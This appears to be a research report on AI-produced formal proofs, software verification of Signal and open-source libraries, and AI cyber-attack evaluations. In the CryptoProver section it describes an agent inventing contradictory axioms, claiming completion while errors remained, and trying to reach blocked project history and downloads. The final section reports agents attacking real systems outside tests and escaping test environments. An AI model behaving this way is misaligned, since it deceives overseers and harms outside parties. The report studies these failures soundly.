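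They also found that a much simpler agent, an ordinary language model that corrected its proofs using error messages from Lean's compiler, could prove all nine. This makes it much easier for other groups to get the same ability, at least for these problems.

The more elaborate agent may still have been useful, because finding nine provable problems among 353 is harder than confirming that a simple agent can prove those nine. Someone who didn't know which problems would succeed would have to try about 39 for every proof, so any difference in cost or reliability between the two agents would add up over the whole set.

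The Lean checks settle whether the nine proofs are valid, but not whether each formal statement matches what Erdős asked. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in science, notes that the solutions hadn't yet gone through peer review at a journal.

These two studies show that by May formal search could solve open problems by itself, within about five months of the informal results. The studies used different problems and models, so they don't show that formal search works better than informal search. Most other AI work on Erdős problems was less independent. *From Solvers to Research* counted entries in a public wiki, with data up to the end of June, and found more cases of formalizing proofs, searching the literature and working with people than of AI solving a problem alone.

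### Why a formal proof usually takes longer

A mathematician can write "by a standard theorem" in an informal proof, but to use that theorem in Lean, someone must first have proved it in Lean. Most Lean projects rely on Mathlib, a shared library that covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and a good deal of graduate mathematics. Suppose a one-page proof uses three theorems that aren't in the library, and the background for each takes 30 pages. The author then has to formalize 91 pages. The 90 pages of background only have to be formalized once, because later proofs can reuse them.

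Autoformalization can also go wrong. For example, the statement "if x − y = 0, then x = y" is true for ordinary numbers, but it becomes false if an AI translates it using Lean's natural numbers. These have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 to be 0, even though 3 isn't equal to 5. The bug in the copy routine came from a similar confusion between kinds of number.

Finally, formal proofs are long and tolerate no gaps. Suppose an informal proof has 500 steps and each is correct with probability 99.9%. The chance that they are all correct is

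$$0.999^{500} \approx 61\%.$$

A reader may accept a proof despite its faulty steps, but Lean will reject it until the author repairs every one. Some results are short enough to avoid this problem. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude. To confirm it, a checker only needs to calculate that a polynomial map has a constant Jacobian determinant and sends two different points to the same point. Others verified the counterexample within a day in Isabelle, another proof checker.

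All three obstacles used to require a lot of human labour. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) quotes a 2005 estimate of 40 hours to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes volunteers who spent a few hours at weekends formalizing the prime number theorem. They worked from a *blueprint*, which divides a proof into small statements and records which ones depend on which.

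AI agents can work through a blueprint much faster than volunteers can, because many agents can work on it at once. An agent can use a statement that another agent hasn't proved yet. If a proof has 2,000 statements that take half an hour each, one agent needs 1,000 hours, but 100 agents need only 10. But if a statement turns out to be false, everything that depends on it may need new proofs.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) tests a system for long formalizations of this kind on two recent papers about Erdős problems. The system formalized all seven target theorems, proving 258 lemmas and theorems and leaving none of the placeholders that Lean allows for missing proofs. One of the seven came from a problem that Aletheia had solved in December 2025. Its formal version appeared in June 2026, so the lag was at most about six months.

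### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, with velocity $u$, pressure $p$, viscosity $\nu$ and external force $f$, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

The Millennium problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, for example by reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. The official version lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. In statements A and B, there is no force ($f=0$) and the flow always stays smooth, in unlimited space (A) or in a repeating box (B). In statements C and D, a smooth force is allowed and the flow can break down in these same two settings.

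OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D of the official problem description, which say that smooth solutions can fail to exist. On 1 September, the company started groups of agents, running an internal model, on different statements of the problem. The successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once. They found a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. OpenAI published the 166-page paper and the formal proof together on 8 September.

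Cook estimates that the same formalization would once have taken 132,800 hours of human labour, assuming that a page of a research paper takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page. He concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude, but he is comparing hours of human labour with the elapsed time for which a large system ran. A commenter on his post guesses that the formalization used $1–2 million of computing, or about what 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time would cost. On that guess, the cost fell by a factor of about 13, though the formalization was still vastly faster.

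NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally believe the proof is correct but find it very hard to learn anything from it. Liu reports disputes over credit and over whether the formal statement captures the informal one.

The paper and the Lean proof also don't match, as a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed in October (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the 17 hours weren't spent only on translating one proof. The mismatch matters less for establishing whether the theorem is true, because a valid Lean proof of the right statement is enough for that.

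OpenAI's result also leaves open what happens without a force. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a proof that the flow can break down even then. This would be a stronger result, since it would refute statement A as well as establish C. The proof comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean. But according to Liu, nobody had independently checked it when he wrote, and Alpöge and Buckmaster hadn't released its numerical part.

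So by early December the forced case had a formal proof, but the mismatch with its paper was unresolved, and the unforced case had not yet been independently checked. Some mathematicians won't publish until the formal proof is ready. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that in September Buckmaster and Alpöge held back a result about a related equation because its Lean verification wasn't finished.

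### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had the resources to formalize one famous theorem quickly. It had also formalized all ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it published in August. Its next release was much larger, and most of it came without formal proofs.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 216 main results had no Lean formalization.

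A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. These 17 are 2.4% of the total, but the true share with errors is probably higher, because nobody could have read all 722 in a few days.

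Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. It also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. The sample is small, but it suggests that the 42% may not be spread evenly across subjects.

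The informal proofs are still likely to be valuable. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of them to be correct or fixable, though he worries about serious errors in some of those without a Lean proof. But Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI system that looks for errors in informal proofs, found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it examined. Liu works on these systems himself, a mistake doesn't necessarily invalidate a proof, and the eleven preprints were a small part of the collection. Even so, counting all 722 manuscripts as proofs overstates how far informal AI mathematics was ahead of formal AI mathematics.

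OpenAI promised to add more formalizations as they became available, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. On 29 November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the formalized share as about 42%. It may have repeated the October number, but if the figure was current, most of the main results had gone almost eight weeks without a formal proof.

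### When the formal proof comes first

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no informal version as detailed as the formal one. The hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. On 20 November Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, and wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. The discovery came late on 15 November, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so formalization delayed the announcement by five days at most.

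Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified the proof the next day. Their method deals with several of the weaknesses that people had found in proof checking earlier in the year:

- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was the same as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Alpöge and Claude therefore couldn't have made the problem easier by changing the statement.
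- The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, which protected them from any malicious code in the original files.
- Several independent checkers accepted it. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

A program also had to check those last proofs, so some trust is still needed, but a false proof would have had to get past several very different programs. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. The certificate covers the classical Riemann hypothesis, though Alpöge also claims a more general version.

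No human yet understands the whole argument, including, by his own admission, Alpöge. Mathematicians know that the theorem is true and are now trying to work out an explanation in ordinary language, which is the reverse of the usual order.

In October, OpenAI claimed that its model had proved part of another Millennium problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. The part it claimed to have proved is that the theory exists. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Informal proofs can take a long time to judge even when experts are available. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) reported that, for ten research problems, correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Producing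 a formal proof might be quicker than waiting for enough people to trust a long informal one.

### How large the gap is now

The answer depends on the problem, as these cases show:

| Problems | Informal proof by AI | Formal proof | Formal lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | No medal-standard result | July 2024, silver standard | None; formal came first |
| IMO 2025 | 19 July 2025, five of six | 28 July 2025, five of six | 9 days |
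| One of Aletheia's Erdős problems | December 2025 | By June 2026 | At most about 6 months |
| Jacobian counterexample | July 2026 | July 2026 | Within a day |
| OpenAI's ten results | August 2026 | Released together | None at publication |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | 5 September 2026 | 6 September 2026 | 17 hours |
| Main results of the 722 manuscripts | 6 October 2026 | About 42% at release | Weeks or months for most |
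| Riemann hypothesis | Four-page note only | 20 November 2026 | None; formal came first |

The gap between informal and formal proof now ranges from zero to a few days for famous problems that an AI company badly wants to settle, for competition problems, and for results that reduce to a short calculation. On these problems, AI is about as good at formal proof as at informal proof, provided that somebody pays for the computing.

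For routine research results, formal proof lags informal proof by at least weeks and probably months. The October release suggests that the lag is mostly due to a lack of effort, because the same company had formalized much harder theorems within a day. Some of the remaining manuscripts may also be hard to formalize because Mathlib lacks the background or because they contain undiscovered errors. The released figures don't separate these explanations.

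Formal proof isn't years behind informal proof, which supports optimism about the capability date. There is less reason for optimism about how many proofs people will actually get. The Navier–Stokes problem got many AI agents and immediate attention from the world's leading mathematicians, while a proof about a controller in an ordinary water utility is more likely to wait for attention, like other manuscripts.

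## Can AI that proves theorems also verify real software?

Before an AI can prove anything about a program, somebody has to write down what the program should do and how the computer running it behaves. Most software has no such statement, whereas the Riemann hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib when Alpöge and Claude set out to prove it.

Between August and November 2026, three teams showed that AI can prove theorems about software that people already use. How much protection these proofs give depends on what they establish, and the three teams proved very different theorems.

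### How a program becomes a theorem

*Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how Microsoft verifies its own encryption library. Engineers first turn the published standard for an algorithm into a formal specification. A tool called Aeneas then translates the program's Rust code into a model in Lean. Both translations must be finished before anyone can prove that the model meets the specification.

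Even a single instruction needs a lot of detail. zkSecurity gives the example of addition on the Ethereum virtual machine, the simulated computer that runs programs on Ethereum. To a mathematician, adding a and b gives a + b. The machine keeps its numbers in a stack, each number has only 256 bits, and a pointer called sp marks the top. So the specification is closer to this:

$$(a,\; b,\; \text{rest}) \;\to\; \big((a+b) \bmod 2^{256},\; \text{rest}\big), \qquad sp \to sp + 32.$$

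The pointer moves by 32 bytes because the operation replaces two numbers with one. About 20 lines of Lean prove that the specification always holds. The "mod" matters because the arithmetic can wrap around to a small number, as n + 8 could in the copy routine.

Engineers also have to choose whether to verify the source code that programmers write or the machine code that a compiler produces from it. A proof about source code leaves the compiler in the trusted base, unless the compiler comes with its own proof, as the C compiler CompCert does. Verifying machine code removes the need to trust the compiler, but the proof is much longer because one line of source code can become many instructions.

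Programs are easier than mathematics in one way, because proofs about them tend to consist of many small steps, which suits a large group of agents working at once. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems about encryption code in 125,000 lines, or roughly 25 lines per theorem. Only 14 of the proofs were longer than 500 lines. By contrast, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took 17 million lines to reach one theorem.

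Encryption code is unusually well suited to verification, though, because it has published standards, fairly short functions, and little interaction with the outside world. Success there is weaker evidence that AI could verify a 30-year-old billing system.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

The most ambitious theorems are about Signal. Suppose an attacker copies the keys from someone's phone just after message 10. Signal keeps changing its keys, so the attacker shouldn't be able to work backwards and read message 9. Once the two phones have exchanged fresh secrets, the attacker shouldn't be able to read new messages either. A formal statement of these guarantees has to specify exactly what the attacker stole and when they lost access, because an attacker who still has access to the phone can keep stealing the new keys.

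According to Libnanews' *Signal*, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code proved properties of this kind, along with confidentiality and authentication. The proofs cover the start of a conversation and the mechanism that later changes the keys.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes an argument in two parts. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million show that the machine code, compiled for Arm processors, does what the specification says. If the protocol keeps message 9 secret and the machine code carries out the protocol, then the machine code also keeps it secret.

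More than 80% of the proof is about the gap between the design and the code that runs. The DeepMind researchers say that real vulnerabilities often occur in this gap. Heartbleed, for example, was a flaw in how OpenSSL implemented a feature, so a proof about the design of the encryption wouldn't have revealed it.

**How much people had to read.** The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 trusted lines of specification and machine model. The ratio is

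$$\frac{26{,}000}{6{,}500{,}000} = 0.4\%.$$

News reports also say that people had to review 1% of the codebase. According to ETV Bharat, this is the portion that the AI agents flagged for a second look when they audited the finished work. It differs from the 0.4%, which is the portion that has to be right for the theorems to mean what people think they mean. If "codebase" means the Lean code, which is the most natural reading, 1% is about 65,000 lines, enough to include all 26,000 trusted lines and another 39,000 that seemed worth checking.

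One person could feasibly read either the trusted lines or the flagged lines. At 100 lines an hour, the trusted lines would take 260 hours and the flagged lines 650. The whole proof would take 65,000 hours, or about 32 years of full-time work.

Human experts reviewed every specification, rather than only what an AI chose to show them. The machine model needs the same careful review, because AI agents wrote the first definitions of how Arm instructions, memory and Linux processes behave.

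To test the specifications, the researchers put two real, previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. Both times, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the code secure, which could just mean that the AI wasn't good enough at proving.

Two bugs are a small sample. A specification that catches only half of all serious bugs would still catch both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time. The test makes it unlikely that the specifications are very weak, but it can't show that they are complete.

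The proofs cover one-to-one conversations but not groups. They also don't cover the Signal app itself, so a flaw in how the app displays or stores messages could expose those messages without contradicting any theorem. And they assume, without proving it, that low-level cryptography such as the basic encryption functions works as specified.

DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri say that nobody had formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed protocol like this before, with or without AI. However, *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how the verification company Cryspen had already helped formally analyze both the design and the implementation of a new part of Signal's key-changing mechanism. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, says that earlier work focused on smaller portions of the code. The claim is therefore plausible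 for the protocol's core as a whole, but not for every part of it.

The earlier work also makes four weeks a less reliable estimate for other projects. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind's researchers said that work helped them go faster. DeepMind didn't disclose the project's cost and found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it verified. An operator with messier code, no earlier proofs and no team from DeepMind would probably take longer.

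### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem proved something much simpler about far more software. They started with the *fuzz test*, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that they took 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs such tests on open-source software.

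Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. A test tries some inputs. Claude turned what the test looks for into a statement about all of them:

$$\text{for all inputs } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB:}\quad \text{program}(x) \text{ exits normally.}$$

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers leave in the code), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so fuzzing could never cover them all.

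Claude proved statements like this for 239 entry points, or about two per library. The proofs cover machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, and total roughly 180 million lines. The average is 750,000 lines per entry point, though РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* gives about 600,000 as typical. Rocq, another proof checker, confirmed the proofs.

Using fuzz tests was a clever way to get specifications because programmers had already written the tests, so nobody had to ask the original developers of old libraries what their code was supposed to do.

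**The bugs.** As with the copy routine, a failed proof can point to a bug. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that some of the bugs Claude found had eluded detection for years. РБК-Украина reports hundreds of them, including:

- a counter in a decompression routine that could drop below zero, wrap around to a huge number and cause an out-of-bounds write;
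- an image-decoder error that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory;
- an out-of-bounds read that depends on the order in which a program performs certain file operations;
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files;
- a logic error that let someone get around a restriction on loading files.

The first is the reverse of the copy routine's bug, since the number wraps around at zero instead of at its maximum. The second shows why testing misses bugs, since fuzzers mostly try much smaller inputs, which run faster. The last wouldn't necessarily cause a crash, so a proof that the program exits normally doesn't rule out other errors of the same kind.

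Claude also repaired bugs and proved the repaired versions correct. For most users, these repairs are probably more useful than the proofs, at least for now. Few phones or servers have RISC-V processors, so their copies of the library contain different machine code, which the theorem doesn't cover. But fixing a bug in the source code usually fixes it on every processor.

**A proved entry point can still be vulnerable.** The proofs assume that a program is single-threaded, contains all its libraries and runs in a modelled Linux environment. They also cover only what the entry point does. For example, the original copy routine has the faulty check "n + 8 > 72". If its fuzz test always sets n to the true length of the input, n stays far below four billion, because every input is smaller than 64 MB. Then n + 8 never wraps, the routine never writes outside the buffer, and a valid proof would go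 through even though the routine is faulty.

A real program might use the same routine but take n from a number the sender wrote in the message. An attacker could then trigger the bug again by sending 4,294,967,290. The theorem was true only of the entry point, not of the program that people run. To rule out the bug there, engineers would have to specify what the routine does for every n, or prove that each program using it passes only safe values.

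"Exits normally" also doesn't require the output to be correct. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input could satisfy it. Even so, memory errors are so common and so useful to attackers that ruling them out for 239 entry points is a substantial result, and the method needs very little human judgement about each new library. This is close to what one would hope for if specifications like memory safety are the easiest to apply on a large scale.

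### Verifying a library for $467

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, the third team (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) verified curve25519-dalek, an encryption library that Signal uses, but not Signal itself. Their system finished in 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in AI computing. The library's original verifiers had reported that their work took three people five months.

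People give the system, CryptoProver, a trusted collection of facts about arithmetic and the library's *contracts*, which state what each public function guarantees. A coding agent writes the rest, including the proofs and the internal specifications for helper functions. Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, then checks the whole library.

An AI can write internal specifications fairly safely. Suppose a public function A relies on a helper B, and the AI has to state what B does. If the AI claims more than B does, the proof about B fails, and if it claims less than A needs, the proof about A fails. A bad internal specification therefore wastes time but doesn't allow a false contract to be proved. The agent wrote a false internal specification during the run and corrected it after a machine-checked counterexample.

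**The five months and the 11.4 hours aren't comparable.** Sun and colleagues reject the comparison themselves. Three people working full-time for five months would put in about 2,400 hours, which would make AI about 200 times faster, but the five months are calendar time, not hours worked. The 11.4 hours also began only after people had supplied the contracts, the trusted facts, a division of the work into targets and the order in which to prove them.

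These preparations limit how much time AI can save overall. If they take a fifth of the time in a verification project, even an AI that proves everything instantly makes the project only five times faster. Sun and colleagues expect a large reduction in human effort, which seems right, but their figures don't measure it.

They also tuned the system on this library and chose it partly because a human proof already existed to compare against. In a second, slightly more informative test, they wrote a specification of ChaCha20, an encryption method, from its published standard, and the system verified an existing program against it in 15 minutes for $4.14. Nobody had verified that program before, but it is small, and the standard left little doubt about what it should do.

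**Invented axioms.** An earlier version of the system started from a copy of the library with every proof removed, which left 1,178 gaps. After 52 hours and $1,452, it reported 97.1% of the library's verification conditions as proved. When Sun and colleagues audited the result by hand, they found that eleven of the "proofs" relied on axioms the agent had made up, and another five had broken proofs elsewhere.

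One invented axiom said, in effect, that any string of bytes $b$ is the correct encoding of any point $P$ on the curve:

$$\text{for all } P \text{ and } b:\quad b = \text{encode}(P).$$

This is contradictory, because two different strings that both equal the encoding of the same point must equal each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Verus was working correctly when it accepted the axiom, since a checker assumes that declared axioms are true.

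The agent's prompt had included an instruction not to add axioms. The agent consistently followed only the instruction that a program enforced, which led Sun and colleagues to conclude that "rules without gates are only suggestions". The final system has eight automatic gates that reject, among other things, new axioms, weakened specifications, changes to the checking tools and attempts to copy the old proof from the project's history.

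The same model, started fresh, proved corrected versions of all eleven properties for $45, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't explain the agent's cheating. The fabrications happened in long sessions, where the agent's growing record of its own work seemed to degrade its performance.

To see how much the gates and other tools helped, Sun and colleagues also ran the same model without them. That run cost $1,117.17, more than twice as much, and the model reported that it had finished while seven errors remained. It also tried 38 times to look through the project's history and five times to download something, but the sealed environment blocked every attempt.

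**An AI with a high benchmark score can still leave gaps in real software.** Most published scores for AI program verification come from collections of small, separate problems. The 96% success rate that Tegmark reported in 2025 would leave 47 of the 1,178 gaps in curve25519-dalek open, and any of them could hide a bug. CryptoProver's early version reported closing about 93% of the gaps on its first pass through the library, and the rest took repeated attempts.

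By 2026 the more useful measure was whether a system could verify an entire library. CryptoProver did so in 11.4 hours with Claude Fable 5, and in 62.3 hours with Claude Opus 4.8, at a cost of $856.55 for the Opus run. Each result comes from a single successful run, so they show the task is possible but not how often CryptoProver would succeed on a library the team hadn't studied.

AlphaProof Code assumes that Signal's low-level cryptography works as described, and Sun and colleagues proved that one important piece of it does. But their proof is about source code in Verus, while DeepMind's is about machine code in Lean. To combine the two, someone would have to show that the Verus contracts imply DeepMind's assumptions and that the contracts still hold in the compiled code.

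Some assumptions would remain even then. The contracts specify that the library does the arithmetic correctly, but they don't rule out an attacker solving the underlying mathematical problem. They also don't cover how long a calculation takes, which can sometimes reveal a key.

### Who says what the software should do?

All three teams used AI for the proofs, but none left it to decide on its own what the software should do. DeepMind's experts worked with models on the security goals and reviewed each goal. Anthropic and Theorem relied on the fuzz tests. Sun and colleagues, who call writing such requirements the "last major human task", relied on contracts and a published standard.

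Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, calls this problem *intent formalization*, which means turning what people informally want into statements that a machine can check. No program can check whether those statements match what the person meant. If a specification says that a valve must open at 90 degrees and the engineer meant 80, every proof about it can still be correct, and only someone who knows what the valve is for can notice the mistake.

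Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human labour in the project went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. A mathematical theorem may take only a few lines to state, but a full cryptographic protocol can require someone to audit a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. It also had Claude write a document that set the Lean code beside a plain English version, which made mismatches easier to spot.

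Each way of getting a specification has its own blind spot:

| Where the specification came from | What the theorem says | A fault it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Existing fuzz tests (123 libraries) | The program exits normally | A decompressed file with the wrong contents |
| Security goals that experts stated (Signal) | Messages stay secret under stated attacks | An app that shows a message to the wrong person |
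| Contracts for public functions (curve25519-dalek) | Each function returns the right value | Timing that reveals a key |
| A published standard (ChaCha20) | The program follows the standard | Another program that uses it unsafely |

The methods work least well where there is nothing to derive a specification from. An old controller may have no fuzz tests, no published standard and no one left who remembers why it waits three seconds before closing a valve. An AI could read the code and write a specification of what it currently does, but that specification would include every existing mistake, even the ones that attackers exploit, so the code could be proved correct with those mistakes in it. The specification could still help show that a replacement behaves like the original, but someone would have to decide which behaviours to keep.

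AI can probably help with this decision too. It can suggest requirements, look for contradictions and show an engineer strange cases that the specification allows. If it proposes 200 requirements for a controller and an engineer needs 15 minutes to judge each one, the review takes 50 hours, far less time than writing them all from scratch. But the engineer is unlikely to notice a requirement that the AI didn't propose. Metz likewise notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

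### When a proof makes people too confident

The founders of Proofcraft, a company that grew out of the seL4 verification, warn that AI-produced proofs could give people false confidence. This can do harm if a proof replaces other precautions. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and an ordinary security audit would find half of them, leaving five. A proof that rules out four of the ten leaves six. If the developers cancel the audit because the program is "verified", their users are left with one more flaw than if there had been an audit and no proof. If the developers do both, and the audit finds half of the remaining flaws, three are left.

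DeepMind's proofs about the code behind Signal's encryption don't cover the app, group messages or the low-level cryptography, so they don't show that Signal is safe. Tom's Hardware nevertheless described the work as a complete formal proof of that code and inferred that Signal is safe.

In a dispute over Cryspen's libraries, Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the company, lists several bugs in software that people associate with verification. One was in an unverified wrapper around verified code. Another was a 32-bit counter that silently overflowed to zero, like n + 8 in the copy routine. The counter supplied *nonces*, numbers that an encryption method must never use twice with the same key. A repeated nonce can let an attacker forge messages with one popular method and read them with ChaCha20-Poly1305.

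Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, says people should be precise about what a proof guarantees and resist simplifying it for a larger audience. He says Cryspen has begun revising its documentation to do this. Symbolic Software complains that his essay still didn't mention the counter. The bug supports Bhargavan's point, because a proof that ChaCha20 follows its standard would have been correct and useful but wouldn't have stopped the program around it from using the same nonce twice.

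## When dangerous capabilities were measured, set beside the verification results

Whether the software proofs of August to November 2026 came early or late depends on what AI attackers could do by then.

The date when AI becomes dangerous can be set by a test result, an AI company's own label, or an attack that did real harm. These dates can be far apart, because a company may label a model dangerous as a precaution, before anyone has shown that it is, and a model can pass a test of its ability to carry out attacks without causing any harm.

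### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. Completing one of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It couldn't finish Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, not in the control systems.

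In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck. If both versions had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their scores would differ by at least three about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished it before.

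Neither range had active defenders, and the models paid no penalty for setting off alarms. This matters a lot in a long attack. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance that somebody would notice and stop the attack, even an attacker who made no mistakes would finish only

$$0.95^{32} \approx 19\%$$

of the time. So AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks that someone had already got into.

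AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving. It tracks the length of the tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by Lyptus Research, which put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months.

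The direction of the trend is much more certain than its rate. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can't show how much further its abilities extend. AISI also limited how much computing the models could use per task. Both limits make the models look weaker than they are. But the tasks are self-contained exercises, and a real attack on a defended network could be much harder.

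AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts GPT-6.2 Astra's record at 12 out of 12, so its true success rate is unlikely to be below about 78%. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

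The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It also lists these reasons for caution: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was responding to alarms, and a configuration mistake let the models start closer to their target than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

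A test shows that an ability existed by the test date, but it may have existed earlier. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so at least one model could probably have solved Zero Energy three months before AISI reported that one could.

Most attackers can use such a model only with its safeguards in place. But they can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and Haigh expects open-weight models to have comparable skills during 2027. He cites an AISI estimate that these models trail the leading ones by four to six months, down from the six to ten months AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. Defenders who missed the first date therefore still have some time before almost everyone can use these abilities.

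### What OpenAI's labels add

OpenAI grades its models' cyber abilities under its own safety framework. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High", the first time it had done so at a launch, and described this as a precaution. In September it designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the top level, "Critical".

These labels determine which safeguards OpenAI applies, so they show when the company thought it had to act. They are weaker evidence of what a model can do, because OpenAI sets the thresholds and judges its own models against them. OpenAI assigned the "High" label two months before any model finished AISI's 32-step range. It assigned the "Critical" label three months before AISI published its Zero Energy result, and that result gave the label some independent support.

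### Unauthorized action and real attacks

AI agents also reached real systems without permission in 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) refers to several incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face, in which an AI was asked only to complete a cybersecurity test but attacked real targets outside it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that agents have escaped from test environments and accessed government systems.

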